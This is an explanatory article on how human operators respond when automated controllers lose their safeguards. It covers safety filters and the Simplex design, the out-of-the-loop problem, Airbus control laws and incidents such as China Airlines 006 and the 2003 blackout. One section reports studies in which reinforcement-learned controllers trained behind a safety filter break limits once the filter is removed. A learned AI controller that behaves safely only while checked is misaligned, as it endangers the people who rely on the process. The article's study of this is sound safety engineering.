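# When an Automated Controller Loses Its Safeguards: How Human Operators Should Respond

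## The controller, its safeguards and the operator

An automatic controller is a device or program that keeps a physical process, such as the flight of an aircraft or the temperature of a reactor, close to a target without a person steering it from moment to moment. Engineers add safeguards such as monitors, alarms, limits on what the controller may command, and interlocks like the one that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift moves. Most installations also have a human operator, who watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Safeguards can fail or switch off, and the operator may then have to act at short notice with a poor understanding of what the machine has been doing. Control engineers work on the technical side of this problem, while the human side is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most human factors evidence comes from cockpits, cars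 and industrial control rooms.

### The control loop and its layers

Controllers of every kind run the same cycle. Sensors measure the process, the controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators (valves, motors, control surfaces) apply the command. The process responds, and the sensors measure it again. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes them in these terms, which would also fit a thermostat. In older equipment, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands. A learned controller instead gets its rule from training, by fitting to data or by trial and error, and nobody can read it like a wiring diagram.

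In this example, which uses invented figures, a pump fills a tank through an inlet valve, and the level must stay below 10 metres. Once a second the controller reads a gauge and sets the valve. The simplest protection is a command limit, or clamp, which stops the controller from opening the valve beyond a permitted maximum. A monitor compares the level and the inflow with a safe range and can override the controller. An automatic shutdown with its own sensor and wiring cuts the pump at 9.95 metres and also halts the rest of the plant. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, argue for keeping safety systems separate from control systems. Alarms protect the tank only if the operator responds to them. The operator has a display, a manual control for the valve, and whatever he or she has understood of the past hour's events.

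An incident over Arizona in May 2016 shows why that last difference matters. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio from his own aircraft, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

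### What can be lost

The right response depends on which part of this arrangement has gone.

If the controller stops, the tank's valve stays where it was and the level drifts, though the shutdown and the alarms may still work. Somebody has to take control of the process, and the main danger is that nobody notices this. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe the Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather. The crew were busy with a red light in the cockpit and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft had begun a slow descent.

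The controller may also keep running without its protection. The process can look normal, because at that moment it is, but nothing would now stop a bad command from reaching the valve. The operator has to decide whether to leave the controller in charge at all. Designers sometimes build this condition in on purpose. Auto GCAS, for example, is inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when a subsystem that supports it has failed, and the pilot can also switch it off. While it is inactive, the aircraft handles just as it did before.

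In a loss of indications, the operator no longer receives the reading or warning that would prompt action. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites the MD-80 airliner that crashed on take-off at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off, and the warning system they relied on to catch such a mistake failed. The situation called for a manual check, but the absence of a warning gave the crew no reason to make one.

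One of these losses can lead to another. Kaber and Endsley also describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, which hid the fault from the pilots until it could no longer do so and they suddenly had to take over. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

### Safety filters and the Simplex design

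Protective layers matter more for learned controllers because nobody can guarantee how the controller itself will behave. Commercial aviation sets the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at one in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues observe that the complexity of neural networks often rules out rigorous guarantees about them. Engineers therefore check the controller's commands rather than its inner workings. A safety filter takes the state of the process and the desired command, and outputs a command that keeps the process safe while staying as close as possible to the desired one. Some filters change the command only as much as safety requires, while others discard it and hand control to a second controller.

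That second approach is the Simplex design, which has three parts: a high-performance main controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes these parts for a main controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha's rule for switching is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept every other command. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary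 controller, derived from the older and well-understood 747, can stabilise.

The system must switch to the fallback controller before it reaches a safety limit, while the fallback can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no rule now, from recoverable ones, from which the fallback controller can guarantee that no rule will be broken later. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in an admissible state, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

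Back to the tank. Suppose that at full inflow the level rises 2 centimetres a second, that no water leaves, and that the valve needs 20 seconds to close from fully open. The fallback controller does one thing, which is to close the valve. While the valve closes, the inflow shrinks steadily to nothing, so the level climbs a further ½ × 2 × 20 = 20 centimetres. Leave the emergency pump shutdown aside, and a tank at 9.85 metres with the valve wide open is below its limit and already lost. At half inflow the valve has half as far to travel and the extra climb is only 5 centimetres. In general, for a level of $L$ centimetres rising at $r$ centimetres a second, the state is recoverable as long as

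$$L + 5r^2 < 1000.$$

The decision module checks once a second, and the level can change between checks. The usual remedy is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the level can change in that time, which is 2 centimetres at full inflow. With the valve wide open, the switch should therefore happen at 9.78 metres.

The same calculation gives the operator's time budget, meaning the time between the failure and the point at which harm can no longer be avoided. Suppose the learned controller jams the valve open at 9.00 metres, and both the filter and the shutdown have failed. The water reaches the limit in 50 seconds, but a person working the same valve must start closing it within 40. If the level is instead at 9.78 metres when the fallback controller fails, the person has one second. A permissive filter improves the plant's performance by letting the controller run closer to the limit,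 but this leaves the operator less time if the filter fails. Auto GCAS leaves little time by design. To avoid annoying pilots, it aims to intervene only after an alert pilot would have done so, when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. A pilot who waits to see whether the system will act therefore has, in practice, no time to recover if it doesn't.

The guarantee also has conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller, and that safety depends on the fallback controller and the decision module running correctly. The mathematical model of the plant must also be close to the real plant. A second copy of the same learned component does not make a good fallback because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, copies share their design faults. Within these conditions, the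 method works on learned controllers, at least at small scale. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report that their version kept a path-following system for mobile robots safe while they injected faults, and shielded a main controller trained by imitation.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the result as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions that reach the machine only under certain conditions. Losing the filter removes those conditions. Engineers have usually verified a conventional autopilot's controller as well, so the machine still has a tested controller if it loses a protective layer. There is no such assurance when engineers accepted a learned controller because of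 its filter and the filter is then lost. Hobbs and colleagues warn designers against using a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller, but they leave the amount of confidence needed to be decided case by case.

A human operator is nearly always at the end of the control chain. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) read recent nuclear, aviation and space guidance as converging on a design that places a learned component behind an independent check and lets a human override both. Their company builds systems of this type, so they have a commercial interest in that reading.

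### Why the person is a weak last layer

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic objection to relying on the operator. She argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including rescuing the process when the automation fails.

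She gave several reasons to expect the operator's takeover to go badly. Manual skills, especially timing and finesse, decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process swinging around its target and then be unable to tell a faulty plant from a clumsy correction. An operator who takes over from a computer in a hurry also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to get this by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. And the takeover comes when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

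Monitoring the plant is no easier for an operator than intervening. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and she asked who would then notice if the alarm system stopped working. Plants also use a computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

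In what researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem, an operator who has been monitoring a system instead of controlling it loses track of what it is doing and is slow to detect, understand and correct a failure. For driving, *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defines the condition by whether the driver is physically controlling the car and how far the driver is monitoring the situation. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, made the system fail, and found that people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. They attributed the poorer grasp mainly to the shift from active to passive processing of information. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supports the general pattern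 that more automation leads to worse performance when it fails.

In an experiment that Gouraud and colleagues review, volunteers who were not pilots caught over 70 per cent of engine faults when they monitored the engine by hand. When automation monitored the engine and they had two other tasks to do, they caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. There was no such drop when supervising the automation was their only task. So part of the problem is that people sensibly turn their attention to other tasks when a machine seems reliable. This diagnosis is milder than Bainbridge's but perhaps no more comforting, since hardly any real operator has only one task.

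In the 2017 tribute *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch, a retired accident investigator, judged that neither research nor experience had resolved the problems Bainbridge raised. Learned controllers probably make at least one of them worse. Bainbridge held that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, and a controller fitted to data generally does not. *Human control of AI systems* (2024) likewise argues that the complexity of what AI systems do makes the out-of-the-loop problem more urgent. These arguments about AI are reasoned from the older findings, and the experiments above used conventional automation.

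Despite these problems, Bainbridge did not want to remove the operator. She wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and that no set of written procedures covers every fault. Her complaint was that people are less effective when they have to act quickly.

### Abrupt handover and graceful degradation

When the system loses a safeguard, it can hand work to the operator in two broad ways. In an abrupt handover, the operator gets full manual control in one step, with little or no warning. For example, a tone sounds, the screen changes to "manual", and the operator now controls the valve. In graceful degradation, the system gives up automated functions in planned steps, so that the remaining ones keep the process stable. In the tank, the learned controller might shut off while the fallback controller holds the level at a safe 8 metres. The operator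 would first choose the target level, and would take over the valve only later, if at all.

Control can be partly automated. Kaber and Endsley divided it into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students tried the levels in a simulated task of clearing moving targets. They handled the most targets when the computer helped to carry out actions and the person alone devised the strategy, and fewer when the two shared the work of generating options. Which functions the automation keeps may therefore matter as much as how many.

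Bainbridge classified failures by how quickly they develop. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If a process can run for several minutes without intervention, a person has time to diagnose the problem and intervene. Failures that run their course within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and she thought that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they need no thought. An aircraft in flight is hard to fit into any such scheme because it can't simply be shut down.

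She also distrusted graceful degradation. A system that degrades gradually hides its own failure, as the 747's autopilot did, so she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An abrupt handover makes it clear who has control, but it also puts the whole workload on a person who may have been out of the loop for hours, at the moment when the process leaves the least room for error. A stepwise reduction keeps the process steady and spares the operator that sudden load, but it risks mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which functions the automation is still performing.

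## How safeguards drop out and what they leave behind

A safeguard can stop acting because its sensors disagree, a computer fails, the process leaves the conditions the designers planned for, the automation reaches the limit of its authority (the range of commands it can give), or somebody bypasses the safeguard. Only the sensor and computer faults involve a broken part. In the other cases, the operator can take over a process in poor condition even though every part may be working as intended.

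### What triggers a disengagement

Every protective layer needs data about the state of the process. If a tank has three level gauges, a computer can discard the one that differs from the other two. If it has two gauges and they disagree, the computer can't determine which is right and is usually designed to stop acting on either. Designers accept this loss because a protective layer that acts on false data can be worse than none. In 2018 and 2019, an automatic flight protection function on the Boeing 737 MAX, called MCAS, activated wrongly and pushed two airliners into dives from which the crews could not recover, killing 346 people.

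Computer failures are easier to plan for because designers can add spares. The Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, so several must fail before the aircraft loses all of its protections.

Automation is also designed to work only under certain conditions. An Airbus autopilot disengages when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, because the aircraft is then close to a stall and outside those conditions. The pilot has to take over in a state that the designers thought too difficult for the autopilot.

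An automated controller can run out of authority while still engaged. Designers often let an autopilot move the controls through only part of their travel, which limits the harm a faulty one can do. If a disturbance needs a larger correction, the autopilot stays engaged at its limit and the aircraft drifts off its path. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that control systems containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. An autopilot that has reached its limit is an older example of this.

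Finally, people bypass safeguards, sometimes for good reasons. Manufacturers disagree about how easy this should be. The Boeing 777's controls become harder to move as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. An Airbus pilot can't exceed the limits by pushing harder, but the crew can get past them by switching to a different set of control rules.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

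Airbus calls these sets of rules control laws. On its airliners from the A320 onwards, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to the law in force. In normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight. The same pull gives the same load factor at any speed. With the stick centred, the aircraft holds its path and the computers adjust the trim, the tail setting that keeps the nose from rising or falling by itself.

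Normal law also provides five protections. It keeps the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g and the nose between 15 degrees down and 30 degrees up. It limits the bank angle, recovers from excessive speed, and stops the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from reaching the point where the wing stalls. When both engines of an A320 failed in January 2009 and the captain landed on the Hudson River, the angle-of-attack protection let him pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling.

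Failures move the aircraft down through the other laws. On the A330 the steps are roughly these:

| Law | Protections that remain | Typical triggers | What the pilot must now do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All five | None | Choose the flight path |
| Alternate 1 | Load factor and bank angle; stall protection may go | Failure of one air data unit, or a fault in the tail, an elevator or a flap sensor | Keep the speed up |
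| Alternate 2 | Load factor; stall and high-speed protection only while the air data are good | Faults in two air data or inertial units | Keep pitch and bank within limits, and perhaps avoid the stall |
| Direct | None, apart from a cap on elevator travel | Failure of all three inertial units or of the primary computers, or faults in two elevators | Everything, including trim |

If even direct law fails, the pilot has a mechanical back-up that uses the trim for pitch and the rudder pedals for direction.

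Each step changes how the aircraft responds to the stick as well as what the computers will prevent. In alternate law 2, moving the stick sideways sets the position of the roll surfaces instead of the rate of roll. In direct law, the stick also sets the position of the elevator, so a given pull has more effect at high speed than at low speed, and a centred stick no longer holds the flight path. The pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand, using a wheel. A pilot who makes the same movements that worked a minute earlier will therefore get a different result.

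In alternate law 2, stall protection survives most of the faults that trigger the law, but it is lost if two air data units fail, or if one fails and the remaining two disagree. This is the worst combination, because the same units feed the pilot's displays. The pilot has to avoid a stall by hand when the airspeed reading may be wrong, as the crew of Air France 447 had to in 2009.

### A fault that the automation was hiding

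The Airbus control laws describe what the pilot loses, but not the condition of the aircraft when that happens. The aircraft is often already in a bad state, because the automation has used up its remaining capacity masking a fault.

The tank shows how this works. Customers now draw water from it, and the valve has to stay 60 per cent open to hold the level at a target of 8 metres. A proportional-integral controller, a common type in industry, sets the valve by the rule

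$$u = K_p e + I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = K_i e,$$

where $u$ is the valve opening in per cent and $e$ is how many centimetres the level is below the target. The first term reacts to the present error. The integral term $I$ adds up past errors, and it keeps changing until the error is gone. Let $K_p$ be 2 and $K_i$ be 0.1 per second. In steady running the error is zero and the integral term supplies the whole 60 per cent.

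Now the tank springs a leak that grows each minute by 1 per cent of the full inflow. A steady error of only 0.17 centimetres makes the integral term grow fast enough to match it. For forty minutes the gauge reads less than two millimetres low while the valve gradually opens from 60 to 100 per cent. Then the valve can open no further and the level begins to fall. An operator who takes over then has a leak of 0.8 centimetres a second and no valve travel left. The level gave no useful warning, but anyone who checked the valve position would have seen the trouble half an hour earlier.

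China Airlines 006, the Boeing 747 whose autopilot concealed a failing engine in Kaber and Endsley's account, followed this pattern in February 1985. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet on autopilot when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the others, and about a minute and a half later the engine flamed out. The thrust of the other three engines then pushed the nose to the right. Pilots correct this with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the roll controls, so it turned the control wheel further and further left. About a minute after the flame-out, the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the autopilot's limit.

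The aircraft then began to roll the other way. It passed through wings level 15 seconds later and was banked 23 degrees to the right 35 seconds after that. The captain was watching the falling airspeed. He switched off the autopilot to push the nose down faster, 67 seconds after the wheel had reached its limit. By then the bank was 64 degrees. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of cloud and seeing the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

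The NTSB gave the captain's failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing one. It also found that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. This masking explains why the captain missed the early signs better than it explains why he missed the later ones. Until the aircraft passed through wings level, the artificial horizon looked almost normal and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. Only the airspeed and the position of the wheel showed that control was getting worse, and the captain neither had his hands on the wheel nor usually included it in his instrument scan. But for the last 50 seconds, the artificial horizon, next to the airspeed indicator, showed the growing bank, and he did not notice it.

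People who want pilots to be able to exceed protective limits often cite this recovery, in which the recorder measured 5.1 g, about twice what Airbus normal law allows. Airbus has replied that an A320 would never have fallen, because its protections would have kept it level. Both claims may be true, since one is about recovering from a fall and the other is about preventing it, but Airbus's claim depends on the protections still working.

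### A jump in the controls

A handover can also disturb a process that was running well. Suppose the tank has no leak and the controller is holding the valve at 60 per cent, but the manual knob is still at 100 per cent, where the operator left it after filling the tank. When the controller disengages, the valve moves to the knob's setting. It takes eight seconds to open fully, and then the level rises by 0.8 centimetres a second. The operator sees the level rising and looks for a fault, but the only problem is the knob's position.

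The valve can also jump when the operator switches from manual back to automatic. Suppose the operator holds the valve at 60 per cent by hand for one minute, with the level steady at 5 centimetres below the target, while the controller keeps calculating in the background. Its integral term grows by 0.1 × 5 × 60 = 30, from 60 to 90, and the proportional term adds 2 × 5 = 10. The valve therefore jumps from 60 to 100 per cent at the switch.

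Bumpless transfer removes both jumps by making the idle side follow the active one. While the controller is in charge, the manual setting continuously copies its output, so it already stands at 60 per cent at the handover. While the operator is in charge, the controller keeps resetting its integral term to

$$I = u_{\text{manual}} - K_p e = 60 - 10 = 50.$$

Its output at the moment of transfer is then 50 + 10 = 60 per cent, and any further change is gradual.

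Boeing's training manual for the 747 had the pilot do something similar by hand. After an engine failure on autopilot, the pilot was to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disengage the autopilot. The rudder would by then be correcting for the failed engine, so letting go of the wheel would have little effect. The captain of flight 006 did not trim the rudder, and within about four seconds of the disconnection the wheel had returned to the centre, which removed the only correction against the roll. This probably made the upset worse but did not start it, since the aircraft was already banked at 64 degrees.

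A mismatch can also be held in the trim, where it is harder to see. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an accident summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the approach of China Airlines 140 to Nagoya in April 1994. The copilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, and he pushed the nose down to get back to the glide path. With the autopilot engaged in that mode, the system countered his push by moving the tail towards its nose-up limit. If a pilot disengages the autopilot in that condition, the aircraft will pitch up strongly as soon as the pilot eases the forward pressure.

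Bumpless transfer, which hands over the controls without a jump, cannot correct a fault that the automation has been masking. On flight 006, it would have handed the captain the wheel at 22.9 degrees left, which was already too little. It also removes a cue, because an operator who feels a jolt knows that something has changed. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems fail obviously still applies, so a smooth handover must come with some other signal to the operator.

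### Little margin left by an optimiser

A controller designed or trained to get the most out of a process will often run it near a limit, which leaves the operator less time to respond, as a permissive filter does.

This example again sets the knob at 100 per cent but ignores the automatic shutdown. A fully open valve needs eight seconds to get back to 60 per cent, and the level rises another 3.2 centimetres in that time. The operator must therefore start closing the valve before the level reaches 9.968 metres. That leaves 250 seconds from the disengagement if the controller was holding the level at 8 metres, but only 37 seconds if it was holding the level at 9.70 metres, perhaps because the owner earns money on stored water.

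Flight 006 had lost some of its margin in this way. Its performance management system aimed for the most fuel-efficient speeds and altitudes, and the airline encouraged crews to use it. It was holding the 41,000 feet the crew had selected. At the aircraft's weight, the long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, and the crew could not expect to restart an engine above 30,000. So when the engine flamed out, the aircraft had to descend or keep losing speed. About a minute and a half later, the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude but did not mention the engine. The aircraft was already in its dive when the clearance came.

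The captain was also watching the airspeed, which was some 90 knots above stalling speed and falling by about a quarter of a knot each second. That left several minutes before a stall, even if the loss accelerated, but the autopilot ran out of roll authority after one minute.

### Learned controllers that depend on their filter

Masking, jumps and thin margins affect both conventional and learned controllers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can have a further weakness if it trained behind a safety filter, because the filter changes which commands are rewarded. Suppose the filter reduces every excessive valve command to the safe maximum. A controller that always commands a fully open valve then gets the same inflow, level and reward as one that always commands the safe maximum. Training therefore doesn't favour the safe command, and without the filter the valve opens fully.

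In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested how often this happens. They trained 880 controllers in simulation, using 88 configurations with ten random starting points each, then ran each controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking task, the craft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres a second. Some controllers trained with a filter and some without, and some in each group also received a penalty, either for breaking a limit or for making the filter intervene.

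The filters were also of two types, Simplex and minimal-change. Each type came in an explicit version, which checked against a predefined safe region, and an implicit version, which simulated the fallback controller to see whether it could still keep the system safe. The table gives average results from Hamilton and colleagues for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

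| Training | Filter in the test | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Implicit simplex | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No filter, penalty | Implicit simplex | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| Filter, no penalty | Implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Filter, penalty | Implicit simplex | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Filter, penalty | Explicit simplex | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
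| Filter, penalty | Explicit minimal change | 93% | 80% | 153 of 391 |

Controllers trained behind an implicit simplex filter without a penalty appear excellent while the filter runs, but succeed almost two thirds less often when it stops. Penalizing interventions fixed this with one type of filter but not with the others. The success rate can also make a controller look better than it is. In the last row, four out of five unfiltered runs still ended in a docking, but the craft was over a limit for more than a third of the time.

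Hamilton and colleagues concluded that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on a filter, and that this can happen only if they train with one. The first row complicates the second claim, because those controllers never trained with a filter and also did far worse when the test filter was off. A drop in performance may therefore show only that the controller never learned the speed limit, whatever the reason. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, but it is useful to a designer because it suggests that the training signal needs fixing.

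The results also varied with the task and with chance. On the pendulum, most controllers did equally well with and without the filter. The exception was a group trained with PPO on the filter's corrected commands instead of their own, which lasted the full 200 steps with the filter and an average of 65 without it. Within a single configuration, whether a controller came to depend on the filter varied with its random starting point. The study also used a second algorithm, SAC, but its controllers almost never docked, so they provide little evidence about whether the choice of algorithm matters. All the results come from simulations of fairly simple tasks.

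Later work supports the main finding, though the results are mixed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), controllers learned a version of the video game Snake against an opponent, some of them with a shield that blocked risky moves. When the researchers switched the shield off, the controller that had trained without one beat all of those that had trained with one. This held even when controllers had lost 100 points for each blocked move during training, so a penalty doesn't reliably prevent this problem. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the filter and its penalty from controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor drone. A measure of deviation in position doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the drone, but the filter and penalty were removed at the same time, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

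Dependence on a safeguard is avoidable, at least when designers set out to avoid it and then test for it. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters a controller's actions during training and also rewards it for safer ones, with the aim of making the filter unnecessary afterwards. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) goes further, saying that the shield may be discarded once the controller has learned an optimal policy. That is safe only if the policy never proposes an action the shield would have blocked, and the Snake and docking results show that this can't be assumed.

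Most recent designs instead treat the controller and its filter as one system. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training with the filter because the controller then trains on the system that engineers will evaluate, and it reports better final performance with the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, but the proof covers only the filtered controller. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the controller learns to "cooperate with the filter", and using the same filter in training and in operation is critical to the method. *FAITH* (2026) puts no safety term in the controller's reward. These are reasonable engineering choices, and they make the filter an essential part of the controller.

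When such a controller loses its filter, the default should therefore be to disengage the controller as well and use the fallback controller or a safe stop. The exception is a controller that engineers have already tested with its filter off. The test has to cover the particular trained copy, since which copies become dependent is a matter of chance, and count broken limits as well as completed tasks. The filter's log is a partial guide. Among the PPO docking controllers, those that hardly ever triggered the filter also behaved well without it. Frequent interventions are harder to interpret, because a cautious filter may also correct a sound controller. In two-dimensional docking, controllers trained without a filter but with a penalty triggered the explicit minimal-change filter about 135 times a run, but broke a limit only about once when it was off.

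Having a person watch the controller while it keeps running is a poor substitute for the filter. In the docking runs where success fell from 92 to 34 per cent, the filter had been intervening in 137 of every 483 steps, so an operator replacing it would have had to catch and correct more than one command in four.

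## How operators find out: alarms, displays and silent failures

An operator can respond to a lost safeguard only after noticing the loss. Sometimes nothing indicates it, and sometimes so many alarms sound at once that the operator can't pick out the one that matters.

A silent loss is hard to catch because a control room is as quiet when the alarm system has failed as when nothing is wrong. Problems are rare, so experienced operators have good reason to trust the silence.

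### An alarm system that stopped without an alarm

In the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, computers collected readings from the company's part of the grid and sounded an alarm when a line tripped (disconnected automatically) or a reading passed its limit. On 14 August 2003, the last valid alarm came at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*. Soon afterwards, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the program's memory overflowed. The system had no way to report that its alarms had stopped.

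Most of the other functions kept working, and the readings on the screens were still correct. FirstEnergy's operators could have paged through the displays by hand to look for trouble, but they had no reason to because they didn't know about the fault.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A backup server took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff received an automatic page after each failure and began repairs, but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem because its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds, and the pens on several paper charts drew a flat line at the last valid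 reading. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the charts.

People outside FirstEnergy had more information. A high-voltage line tripped and reconnected at 14:27, and a neighbouring company rang five minutes later to ask about it. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for the event and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Three major lines then failed and stayed out of service, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each after touching an overgrown tree. The regional coordinator's computers received alarms from FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

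A control room operator told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm. An operator's log has an entry about lost alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not establish when he wrote it. The staff considered a full restart but decided against it, because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious. The collapse began at about 16:06 and left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported. The operators had some time to do this, because an hour passed between the loss of the first of the three lines and the collapse.

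### A display that hid the loss

FirstEnergy's operators received no information about the fault, whereas signallers on the Cambrian Coast railway in Wales received false information. That railway has no lineside signals. A control centre radios each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, the driver sees the speed on a screen, and equipment on the train enforces it. In October 2017 the data included seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the approach to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming.

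*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the loss to an automatic restart of the signalling computer at about 23:10 on 19 October. The computer failed to reload the restrictions from a second system, but the signallers' display still showed them as loaded. Such restarts happened ten to twelve times a year, and the staff followed their usual procedure and let the trains run again.

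The designers had meant the signallers to check the reload independently by looking at the display. But a single software fault affected both the reload and the display, so the check gave the right answer only when the reload had worked.

Trains started at 07:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers over the line reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at roughly 80 km/h. Its driver then told the signaller that his screen was not showing the restrictions, and a technician confirmed that no train was receiving them. Nobody was hurt. The loss had gone unnoticed for nearly eleven hours, though trains ran for less than three of them.

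The railway's rule book also requires drivers to learn the temporary restrictions from a weekly notice, which they can compare with the screen. This was a weak safeguard here because the restriction had been in force since 2014, and even the driver who reported the fault did so only after passing through it. RAIB recommended a technical solution so that the railway would no longer rely on signallers to verify the reload.

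### Recorders frozen at full power

At the Nine Mile Point 2 nuclear plant in New York State, the crew could see straight away that something was badly wrong, but they didn't know which instruments to believe. At 05:48 on 13 August 1991, a transformer fault shut down the generator, the turbine and the reactor. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1991), reports that the voltage on part of the plant's supply fell to about half its normal level for about a fifth of a second. This stopped five of the eight "uninterruptible" power supplies that fed equipment not classed as essential to safety.

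The control room lost its annunciators, the panels of labelled windows that light up and sound when something is abnormal. It also lost the plant computers, the display of control rod positions, the radio and paging systems and some of the lighting. Some recorders stopped at their last reading, so the ones for reactor power still showed 100 per cent after the reactor had shut down. The operators found the true figure on back-panel meters, which still had power.

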